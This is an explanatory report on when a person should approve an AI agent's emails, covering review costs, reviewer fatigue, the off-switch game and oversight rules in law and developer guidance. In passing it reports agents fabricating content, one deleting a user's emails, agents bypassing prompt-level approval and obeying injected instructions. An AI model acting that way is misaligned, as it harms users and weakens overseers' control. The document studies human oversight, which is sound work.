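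Staging also makes up for a weak reviewer when the fault is systematic. If all ten reminders are wrong and she has a 13.6% chance of catching each one, the same rate as Anthropic's testers, she has a 77% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that her chances are independent. If she never opens the invoices, she will miss the wrong amount in all ten reminders.

The first ten recipients are still real customers. If the agent attached the list of debtors to every reminder, sending the reminders in stages would cut the number of outsiders who receive the list from 200 to ten, but even one is too many. She should therefore check the first ten as drafts before sending them.

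After these emails go out, the customers can add what they know. One may reply that he agreed by phone to pay next month, which might lead her to look for similar agreements among the other 190. She should read the replies herself, since an AI Village agent mistook a rejection for an endorsement. Silence doesn't prove that the emails were right, because someone who receives another customer's reminder may ignore it.

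Ten random customers may not include anyone with a part-paid invoice or a recent change of address, so she could deliberately include some difficult cases among the ten. She should also check a few of the later reminders. Most of AI Village's agents were accurate when they began emailing games journalists but started making things up after about five to ten emails, so an accurate first batch could have been followed by 190 bad ones.

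## When an approval costs more than it saves

Whether the bookkeeper should also check the other 190 reminders depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how much harm a wrong email does, and how many of the wrong ones she would notice.

### The break-even rule

Let *p* be the chance that an email is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes out, *d* the bookkeeper's catch rate, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the company loses *p* × *L* per email on average. With one, it pays *c* and still loses (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L* on the errors she misses. Approval therefore pays when

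*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose that one email in 100 is wrong, that a wrong one costs $500, and that a review takes one minute at $40 an hour, so *c* is about $0.67. If the bookkeeper catches 13.6% of the errors, like Anthropic's testers, each review saves an average of $0.68 and the company gains about a cent. If she catches 60%, roughly the rate among Yan's participants, each review saves an average of $3.00. Over the whole batch, she spends $133 of her time to prevent $136 of losses in the first case and $600 in the second.

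Meteorologists used a simpler rule of this kind to work out what a weather forecast is worth. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) traces the rule to Murphy (1977) and applies it to reviewing answers. An answer is worth reviewing when the chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss the fault would cause. This version assumes the reviewer finds every fault. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, allows for errors that remain after review. The reviewer may have introduced some of these herself, for example by changing a correct balance to a wrong one. If 0.2% of emails are wrong after she reviews them, an agent that gets only 0.1% wrong would do better without her.

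She may also refuse good emails. If she wrongly refuses a share *f* of them, at a cost of *G* each, the condition becomes

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c* + *f* × (1 − *p*) × *G*

Suppose sorting out a mistaken refusal takes three minutes and costs $2. Hossain's volunteers refused between 8% and 14% of good requests, depending on the screen. At 8%, refusals add about $0.16 to the cost of each review. That makes little difference for a reviewer who catches 60% of errors, but one who catches 13.6% now costs more than she saves. Refusing one good email in 150 would wipe out her one-cent margin.

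### What a better model changes

Now suppose that a better model and a well-tested skill reduce the error rate to 0.1%. At $500 per wrong email, a review saves only $0.07 or $0.30, depending on the reviewer, and neither is worth 67 cents. If a wrong email costs $50,000, the same reviews save $6.80 or $30, and both are worth paying for. This table shows how large the loss must be before approval pays:

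| Chance that an email is wrong | Reviewer catches 13.6% | Reviewer catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $490 | $111 |
| 0.1% | $4,900 | $1,110 |
| 0.01% | $49,000 | $11,100 |

If an agent makes a tenth as many mistakes, the break-even loss is ten times higher. But the remaining mistakes are no less harmful. A customer who is sent the list of debtors learns the same things whether the agent makes this mistake every month or once in ten years. As agents improve, approval therefore remains worthwhile only for the gravest actions.

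An average loss can hide those actions. If 99 wrong emails cost $5 each and the hundredth costs about $49,500, the average is about $500, but nearly all the value of approval depends on whether the bookkeeper catches the hundredth. If she catches every misspelled name but misses the list of debtors, she catches 99% of the wrong emails and prevents about 1% of the loss.

The company can also lower *L* by sending a link that it can disable instead of an attachment. If the harness showed the invoice balance beside each email and a review took ten seconds, *c* would fall to $0.11. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would then break even at a loss of $185 instead of $1,110.

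A better model is sometimes cheaper than a reviewer. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared Claude Haiku, a small model whose drafts were reviewed, with the larger Claude Sonnet working alone. No errors got through in either arrangement, but Haiku with review cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. The comparison covered only 20 packets of work, too few to show which arrangement would miss rare errors more often.

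The rule also treats a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $50. A small company that couldn't survive a $50,000 loss should be willing to pay more than $50 to avoid the risk. *L* should include the harm to customers whose debts become known, even if they never claim compensation.

### Reviewing after an automated check

If an automated reviewer stops 89% of the wrong emails before the bookkeeper sees them, the error rate falls from 1% to 0.11%. With *L* at $500, her review then saves $0.07 per email if she catches 13.6% of the remaining errors and $0.33 if she catches 60%, both less than the review costs.

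This calculation assumes that she catches the errors the automated reviewer misses as often as she catches the others. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused 14.6% of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. If she caught only 5.2% of the errors that the automated reviewer missed, her review would save about three cents per email and would break even only if a wrong email cost nearly $12,000.

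With email, the relationship could be reversed if most of the errors the automated reviewer misses are ones it had no way to detect, such as a wrong balance. Before adding or dropping her review, the company should therefore measure what share of the errors she catches in emails that have passed the other checks.

An AI reviewer can also follow the break-even rule, at least roughly. In *Counting the Bandages*, Claude Sonnet 5.5's prompt put the time to look up a line at three minutes and the loss from an escaped error at ten hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average once the error rate exceeded 4.5%. Across 540 sessions, the model nearly always checked every line or none, and it switched close to the break-even point. Partial checks would also have been useful, though, so all-or-nothing checking wasn't the best policy. The model had also been told the error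 rate, which a company would have to find out.

### Asking less often to catch more

The catch rate isn't constant either. Suppose the bookkeeper catches 17% of errors in her first 50 emails and 5% in the other 150, as the testers did early and late in their sessions. At an error rate of 1% and a loss of $500 per error, each of the first 50 reviews saves $0.85 on average and each of the rest saves $0.25, so only the first 50 save more than they cost.

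Her average catch rate over all 200 emails is 8%. If she reviewed only 50, she would stop more errors in total as long as those 50 contained at least half of the wrong emails. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves the corresponding rule for a limited review budget. The rule is to send people the cases with the largest expected saving, after subtracting the cost of review, and to stop when that saving reaches zero. For the bookkeeper, those cases might be emails with large balances, new addresses or unusual attachments.

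*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates reviewer fatigue. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 50 requests, sending every action to the reviewer let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 72% of actions let only 22% through. This result follows from the assumed decline, which Turan didn't measure in people. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) assumes instead that reviewers improve as they warm up and tire only later. If that is closer to the truth, asking the bookkeeper about only two emails a day could also be a mistake, because two may be too few to warm up.

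Attention may decline over a longer period too. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents approved 27.9% of it in their earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, when they requested changes half as often. The code may have improved in the meantime, so these figures don't directly measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

The way errors spread is also a reason to check some emails that the simple rule would let through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models how errors spread when later actions build on earlier ones that nobody reviewed. In its example, the expected harm from an action is a third of the cost of reviewing it, so the company should review nothing if errors stay separate. Because they spread, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The numbers are invented, but an agent that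 copies each month's balance from the previous reminder would spread errors in this way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses much the same calculation to study whether an AI system would let people switch it off. A robot whose goal is to get the best result for a person is considering an action worth *U* to that person. The robot is unsure of *U*, which may be negative. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

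Compared with the better of the other two choices, waiting gains

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

where E means the expected value and π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*. A person with perfect judgment allows every good action and stops every bad one. Waiting then never does worse than acting alone, and it does better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

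Suppose a correct reminder is worth $20 to the company, a wrong one costs it $500, and 1% are wrong. Sending without asking is worth $14.80 on average, and asking a perfect judge first is worth $19.80. The $5 difference is *p* × *L*, the most that approval can save per email on average. An imperfect judge misses some wrong reminders and refuses some correct ones, so the gain falls to *d* × *p* × *L* − *f* × (1 − *p*) × *G*. This is the break-even rule before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time. *G* is now $20 because a refused reminder never goes out.

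Deferring loses its value if the robot already knows what the person wants or if the person judges badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*)

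Here π′ measures how much more willing the person becomes to allow an action as its value rises, and *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and the quality of the person's judgment. The second is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. If the bookkeeper approves everything, both terms are zero and asking her only wastes her time, but if she refuses emails at random, asking her does harm.

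*The Off-Switch Game* assumes that an imperfect person is most likely to make mistakes when little is at stake. This may be too generous to tired reviewers, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops that assumption and works out the robot's best choice for any pattern of human error.

The game also lets the robot decide whether to defer. An agent that has the wrong customer's address but is confident it is right has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective. An approval gate in the harness avoids the problem of overconfidence, because the company can set the gate according to measured error rates instead of the agent's confidence.

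Later work also accounts for the burden of asking. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), agents asked a question only when the expected benefit of the answer exceeded the burden on the user. Across four kinds of task, including booking flights, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps, with the agent choosing whether to ask and the person choosing whether to pay attention. Two language models trained to play these roles learned to coordinate at risky moments and committed fewer safety violations. Because a model played the person, though, the test left out the boredom that affects the bookkeeper.

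### When to check during a long task

Sending a reminder is the last of several steps, and the bookkeeper could check the work at any of them. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people supervise agents. When the final result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps to find the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after it. Frequent checks take time, but a late check can leave more steps to search and redo.

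One model finds the checkpoints that minimise a task's expected total time. It works backwards from the end of the task, using the agent's chance of getting each step right and the time needed to confirm a result, find an error and redo a step. In an experiment with 48 people, these checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. They cut the time by about 29% when the error came early, but made the task slightly longer when it came late.

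The model's recommended number of checks falls as the agent improves. In a simulated task of 16 steps, it was one after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, and only one, at the end, when the agent got 99% right. Participants were poor judges of how much checking a task needed. Many thought that filling a shopping cart was too simple to need much, although agents often failed at it.

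The recommendation works for drafts but not for sent emails, because the model includes only time and assumes that the agent can redo any step. A single check at the end of the bookkeeper's task would come after 200 customers had received their reminders. Zhou and colleagues mention an email to the wrong recipient as a harm they left out, and suggest that future versions require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent is. The bookkeeper can get most of the benefit by treating sending as a separate task. She would check the exported balances early, since an error there spoils every draft, and check the drafts before the agent sends any.

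### What nobody has measured for email

Researchers have yet to measure most of these quantities for an agent's outgoing business email. The nearest figure for *d* comes from medicine. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor fixed all four. A catch rate of one third would save the bookkeeper's company $1.67 per email in the first example. But the bookkeeper might catch a smaller share, because errors are far rarer in the emails than in the drafts the doctors reviewed, more than a fifth of which were faulty.

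*READY or Not* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's cases a company must send to people to reach a given level of reliability. The result is sensitive to the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering that rate from 90% to 80% increased the share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points.

Less is known about the other quantities. For *c*, Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, but editing a reply to a patient is different work from checking a reminder against an invoice. Benchmarks measure error rates on harder or deliberately tempting tasks, so they don't give *p* for routine correspondence. Nobody has published the typical loss from a wrong email, the share of good emails that reviewers refuse, or how often human and automated reviewers miss the same errors.

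The bookkeeper can still use the rule by calculating how rare errors must be before approval costs more than it saves. For a $500 mistake and a reviewer who catches 60%, the threshold is one email in 450. By the rule of three, about 1,350 error-free, properly checked emails would show that the agent's error rate is below that threshold. At 200 emails a month, that takes seven months. For a $50,000 disclosure, the threshold is one in 45,000, and a long enough record would take 56 years.

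## The comparison with a junior employee

People who would rely on the agent often compare it to a junior employee. No company would ask a new clerk for 56 years of error-free letters before letting them write to customers alone. A manager trains a junior, sets limits and corrects mistakes, but doesn't read every email the junior sends. An essay on the website of O'Reilly, a technology publisher, points out that companies run on imperfect people and mostly survive, because they restrict what each person can access and hold people to account. (Its author works for a company that sells software for controlling agents.) In *Claude's Constitution*, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith compare Claude to an experienced senior professional, whom others trust to use judgment instead of following a rigid checklist. They still prefer firm rules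 where mistakes are serious enough.

People who favour approval describe the same junior differently. *The approval moment*, by Agent FM, a company whose agent always waits before sending, describes a junior colleague who looks things up, fills in the spreadsheet and writes the reply without asking, but leaves the sending to the boss. The blog moto-westai says that nobody gives a new employee the root password, which unlocks a whole computer system, on the first day.

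Both descriptions fit real offices. A clerk in their second year sends routine reminders alone but still takes a letter threatening court action to the manager for approval. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much to trust the agent, but it suggests ways to manage the agent.

### What carries over

Most of what a company does with a new clerk has a version for the bookkeeper's agent:

| With a new clerk | With the agent |
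|---|---|
| Probation | It writes drafts until enough of them have been right |
| A signing limit | It sends reminders alone only up to a set balance |
| Written procedures | It follows a skill, and the harness enforces the checks |
| Spot checks | Someone compares a random sample of sent emails with the invoices |
| Bringing unusual cases to the manager | It stops if a customer disputes the bill or has a new address |

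Some teams arrive at these arrangements on their own. For *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people at a large technology company whose teams shared an AI agent in their group chats. One compared the agent to a junior who gets easy tasks first and more freedom after doing them well. Another interviewee's team treated it as a new hire and kept it to low-stakes work in internal chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. The bookkeeper could do the same by having her agent start with messages to the sales department before she lets it write to customers.

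The agent's access should be narrower than a clerk's, though. The O'Reilly essay says that an employer gives people broad, lasting access partly because it vetted them when it hired them. An agent needs access for one task and should lose it afterwards. The essay compares this to a visitor's badge, which opens only the doors that both the visitor and the escort may use. By that rule, the bookkeeper's agent could read the unpaid invoices but not the payroll, even if she can read both.

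### Where the comparison breaks down

A reprimand works on an employee partly because of its possible consequences. Qadri and colleagues point out that workplace discipline assumes people feel shame and care about their reputation, and they say an agent does neither. South Park Commons' *Trusting Your Agent Is Overrated* describes an agent, "Alex", that sometimes needs the same reminder twice. When Alex reports that it has learned from a mistake, the author can only ask how it knows and decide whether to believe the answer.

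If the company can correct the skill and rerun the tests, it doesn't need the agent to feel sorry. One correction then reaches every copy of the agent, whereas a manager has to correct each clerk separately. Fear also gives employees a reason to hide their mistakes. But as the O'Reilly essay notes, people under investigation face growing pressure to tell the truth, while an agent will give a confident explanation whatever is at stake. So instead of questioning the agent as it would a clerk, the company needs a trace that the agent didn't write.

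The agent's speed also leaves less time to catch a mistake. A clerk who spends three minutes on each reminder needs ten hours to send 200, so the first annoyed customer may phone before the clerk is halfway through. The agent can send them all before anyone has read the first one. The company can easily slow the agent to any pace it chooses by setting a daily cap or sending the reminders in stages.

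Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If ten clerks each have an independent 5% chance of misunderstanding the rule about disputed invoices, the chance that all ten get it wrong is about one in ten trillion. For ten copies of an agent with the same 5% chance of error that all read the same skill in the same way, it is 5%. The average number of mistaken workers is the same in both cases, but the clerks will almost certainly include somebody who notices the mistake. Real copies fall between these two cases, since a model can read the same instruction differently from one run to the next.

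But this sameness also makes testing very valuable. A company can put an agent through 3,000 practice invoices before its first day, which it could not do with a job applicant, and the result applies to every copy of the agent. This is the best reply from supporters of trust, although the tests cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

An agent's abilities are also more uneven than a person's. An interviewee in a study by Qadri and colleagues said that agents can be excellent at finding software bugs and still get all the social norms wrong, which is rare in people. The agent in that study tagged a vice-president in 16 separate bug reports, although executives don't normally fix bugs. A manager who sees a clerk reconcile a difficult account can reasonably assume that the clerk also knows not to attach the list of debtors, but the company has to test an agent for that separately.

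Unlike a clerk, an agent can also change overnight when its model is updated, and its track record may then no longer apply. The company can rerun its tests to recover much of the evidence, and keep using the old version in the meantime if the provider still offers it.

Hostile text is harder to deal with. The O'Reilly essay likens a prompt injection to a stranger's note telling an employee to ignore their instructions, except that the agent obeys it. People fall for fraudulent emails too, and some recent models resist nearly all the attacks in published tests. But an attacker who finds wording that works on one copy of an agent can use it on every copy, whereas a deception that fools one clerk may fail on the next. So the limits on what the agent can send, and to whom, have to stay after probation ends.

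An agent can also do harm by following a bad instruction faithfully. If the bookkeeper's boss writes "chase everyone who owes us money", a clerk might ask whether that includes the customer who is about to sign a large contract. According to the essay, agents don't question instructions in this way unless someone tells them to. That is too sweeping, since Claude often stops to ask questions, but models differ widely in how often they do.

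Finally, nobody can fire an agent or make it pay for the damage. This may change little for the customer, because an employer is often responsible for a clerk's mistakes too. It matters more to the bookkeeper, who may be the only person to blame if the agent sends the wrong letter. If a clerk sent it, the clerk and the manager would share the blame.

### Who really decides

A person whose signature is required doesn't necessarily control the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). For example, a company's top executives have the right to refuse a division's projects but often approve whatever the division proposes.

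A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but if she hasn't studied the matter, her own choice may well be worse. As long as the subordinate's proposals are good on average, she does best to approve them unread. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision, although she keeps formal authority.

The bookkeeper is in this position whenever she has no time to check. If a correct reminder is worth $20 and a wrong one costs $500, approving everything is better than refusing everything as long as fewer than about 3.8% of the reminders are wrong. Only three of the 200 are wrong, or 1.5%, so an approver who can't look anything up should approve them all, including the three bad ones.

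Aghion and Tirole also explain how much a superior will try to find out. Let *B* be what the best choice is worth to her and *s* the chance that she learns enough to make it herself. The subordinate's proposal is worth α*B* to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1. If the subordinate always has a proposal, her expected payoff is

*s* × *B* + (1 − *s*) × α*B* − *g*(*s*)

where *g*(*s*) is the cost of informing herself. The first term covers the cases she decides, and the second covers the cases in which she endorses the proposal. Raising *s* slightly gains her (1 − α)*B* for each unit of *s*, so she investigates until the extra cost reaches that amount. As in the break-even rule, the better the proposals are, the less she gains by looking. Some of the inattention that looks like fatigue may therefore be a reasonable response to an agent that is nearly always right.

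Overload has the same effect because checking takes time. Suppose the bookkeeper has an hour and needs a minute to compare an email with its invoice. She can check 60 of the 200 reminders, so she decides 30% of them and approves the rest unchecked. If the company gives her four more agents with 200 emails each, she still signs everything but decides only 6%. A deadline has a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole mention outside examiners of a thesis, who usually have to accept it if they get involved only when the finished document arrives.

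*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies this theory to AI systems that advise managers. It argues that a system that chooses the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers still sign off. The bookkeeper can refuse any reminder the agent shows her, but if the agent leaves out a customer and the screen doesn't show this, she can't object.

When the subordinate is a person, this loss of control has a benefit. A subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding good proposals, so a superior who interferes less gets more initiative. Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organisation in their model always overloads its managers somewhat, because an overloaded manager can't interfere much. This part of the theory probably doesn't apply to agents. The bookkeeper's agent will search the accounts just as thoroughly after she has refused its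 last three emails. Leaving it alone saves her time, but she has no reason to expect it to try harder.

Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior reviews the result, reversing it only if letting it stand would do more harm than reversing it. This suits editing a draft, but not sending an email that discloses the list of debtors.

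Deliberately leaving small matters to a subordinate is different from approving them unread. If the bookkeeper lets reminders under $500 go out without her, she gives up control over those but has more time for the rest. Clicking through all 200 means she loses control over most of them without choosing which, while the records show that she approved every one. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) calls an approval substantive only if the approver can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely refuse. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the approver may be blamed for results she couldn't control.

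### Tool, intern, service provider, teammate or expert

People don't all think of an agent as a junior. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, found that people often treat agents as one of five things, and each leads to a different kind of supervision:

| Role | What the person does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Gives a command and checks the result | This is too little once the agent acts on its own |
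| Intern | Explains the context, inspects the work closely and adds duties gradually | The person wastes time on work the agent already does reliably |
| Service provider | Sets the result, the limits and the cases to refer back | The person loses sight of how the agent works |
| Teammate | Works alongside it and exchanges feedback | The person assumes it shares their knowledge or responsibility |
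| Expert | Asks it for analysis and advice | The person stops questioning it |

Ferrazzi and Smith advise choosing the agent's role by task. The bookkeeper might treat the agent as a service provider for ordinary reminders and as an intern for disputed bills. She may not be entirely free to choose, because the way a company arranges the work also gives the agent a role. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) found that healthcare workers treated AI as an assistant and made the final decisions themselves, while in the management cases it studied, the AI's output became the default instruction that workers followed.

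Executives disagree about whether to encourage people to compare agents to human workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Should you treat AI agents as colleagues?* that Eric Kelleher, president of the software company Okta, gives agents names such as Leo and Hank and includes them in business reviews. Francine Katsoudas, an executive at Cisco, would call an agent part of the workflow but never a colleague.

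Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether what people are told about a document's author affects how carefully they check it. They gave managers in finance and human resources 20 minutes to review the same five documents containing errors. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts, some that the author was "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them, and some that it was a human employee called Alex.

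Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the label made no significant difference. But among those whose companies already listed AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who believed an AI employee had written the drafts scored about 16% lower on a measure of accuracy in finding errors than those who believed they had used a tool. They were also 22 percentage points more likely to ask for another review, and they assigned 9 points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI.

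This is suggestive evidence from a preliminary paper. In the wider survey, 23% of managers worked at companies with agents on their org charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, the effect was measured in roughly 60 people under each label. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports the drop as 18% without mentioning that it came from a subgroup, but Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* makes this clear. Krass also quotes a manager at a company with an agent called Kevin, where people respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

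Wiles suggests a reason in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*. Before sending an email that ChatGPT had drafted, she would read it, because her name is at the bottom and she is clearly responsible for it. Responsibility is less clear with an "AI employee", because managers tend to assume that their company wouldn't have given them a bad one.

A company can therefore use the methods it uses with juniors without calling the agent a junior. In an exercise from Anthropic's *What a strong team looks like*, teams write down who leads each job, who drafts, and how someone checks the work. They keep every decision that needs judgment with a named person. For the reminders, the bookkeeper would lead and the agent would draft. The emails would go out under her name, and the company would give her enough time to compare the important ones with their invoices.

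## What laws, official guidance and developers' own rules require

A company that gives its bookkeeper final approval over an agent's important emails, and enough time to check them, does more than the law requires. Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the main US statute on electronic contracts requires a person to approve each email an agent sends. Singapore's official guidance comes closest, but it is voluntary.

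### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's rule on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or reverse it, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

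An agent could meet all these conditions without asking permission. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require human approval before irreversible actions, but one could argue that it implies this, since a power to override is of little use after such an action has been taken.

The EU AI Act explicitly requires human approval before action for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border work.

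Article 14 also requires providers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware that they may rely on it too much ("automation bias"). *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this duty is hard to enforce and that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A warning on the approval screen might satisfy the wording even if the bookkeeper soon stopped noticing it.

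These rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in an amendment that Cooley, a law firm, dates to July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Whether an email agent is high-risk

The list of sensitive uses covers eight areas, including employment, essential services and law enforcement. Only the specific uses named under each area count. Sending invoice reminders isn't one of them, so an agent built only for that job would fall outside Article 14.

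General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads this as, in effect, a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. The bookkeeper's agent could be high-risk because its maker also advertises it for screening job applicants. The guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version won't bind the EU's Court of Justice.

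The company could also take on the legal duties of a provider if it took an agent that wasn't high-risk and had it assess which private customers are creditworthy.

Adding a human approval step would not take a system out of the EU's high-risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose, and that high-risk systems must have human oversight anyway. However, human involvement can help show that a system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, in which case it may be exempt if it doesn't profile people. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid the high-risk class either, because the Commission would assess them together if their linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

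### Singapore's checkpoints

Singapore launched its framework for agents in January 2026, and Conventus Law describes it as the first in the world written specifically for them. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), comes from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority. It recommends that companies define "significant checkpoints" at which a person must approve what the agent does. These can include:

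- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending communications
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

The second item, read literally, covers all 200 reminders, but IMDA offers the list as examples and warns that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale. It suggests letting people edit a complex plan before they approve it. The bookkeeper could reasonably approve all 200 reminders at one checkpoint, from a table of recipients, amounts and attachments, though IMDA doesn't address that case.

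In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which automates office work, decided how much human involvement each type of IT request needed by scoring how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix for another 30%. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

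Invoice reminders don't fit this scheme well because most are minor but irreversible. Dayos's lowest tier is for minor, fully reversible actions, and its highest is for serious ones that are hard to reverse. If the company sorted reminders by reversibility alone, the agent could never send one. Sorting by severity alone would let the agent send the debtors' list too, unless the harness checked attachments separately.

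IMDA also wants companies to audit the reviewers, which Article 14 doesn't require. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they decide, since a low rejection rate or a short response time may be a sign of rubber-stamping. But careful reviewers also reject very little when nearly all the proposed actions are good, so a company would need to plant errors to tell careful reviewers from careless ones.

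In its advice on OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Yue's emails, IMDA recommends enforcing human approval through controls in the system rather than instructions in the prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should refuse the action.

### What companies told the US government

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, asked for comments on agent security. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. It cited the approvals feature in Copilot Studio, its software for building agents.

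*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is Perplexity's response, which draws on its experience of running agents for millions of users. Perplexity and Anthropic (2026) both warned of approval fatigue in their responses, five months before Anthropic published its experiment with testers. All three companies sell agents, and a duty to approve every action would make their products slower to use, but the experiments support the warning.

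If Microsoft's rule relied on the agent's own uncertainty, it would miss mistakes the agent was confident about, such as sending the reminder to the wrong customer. A rule based on an action's impact might stop the debtors' list if the software recognised what the file was.

*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, by Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, is NIST's overview of the comments and doesn't set a standard that a company could follow. Anthropic has separately proposed that NIST and other standards bodies maintain shared benchmarks, including one for how reliably agents reveal that they are unsure. Until such benchmarks exist, a company that adopts Microsoft's rule has to rely on its supplier's tests or run its own.

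### Rules that developers write for their models

Developers also write documents describing how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution favours "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. To teach this, Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing. But Anthropic doesn't want Claude to stop at every question, because Claude would lose most of the autonomy that makes it useful.

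Anthropic distinguishes gaps the agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference that only the user can settle. The bookkeeper's agent should check for itself whether a customer paid this morning. The bookkeeper should decide whether to chase a customer for payment when that customer is about to sign a large contract, but can do so only if the agent recognises that there is a decision to make.

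OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Under the new version, instructions are usually the clearest evidence of what people want. An agent told to "send these 200 reminders" therefore has good reason to send them, but one told to "sort out the overdue accounts" has to judge how far its task extends.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is stricter about obstacles than Anthropic's constitution. It requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules. If the mail tool accepts only addresses on customers' accounts and one customer's account has none, an agent following Microsoft's draft would leave that reminder unsent, while one following Anthropic's constitution would probably ask the bookkeeper for the address.

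Getting models to follow such rules is difficult. Even Claude Sonnet 5 consulted the user in fewer than half of its AuthorizationBench runs. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so there is no evidence of how well a model would follow it.

### Who answers for a wrong message

The extent of a person's authority is central to agency law, which covers people who act for others. Zhang and colleagues quote the American Law Institute's definition, under which two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. A company is generally bound by what its clerk does within the authority it gave. It can also be bound if its own conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the clerk had authority.

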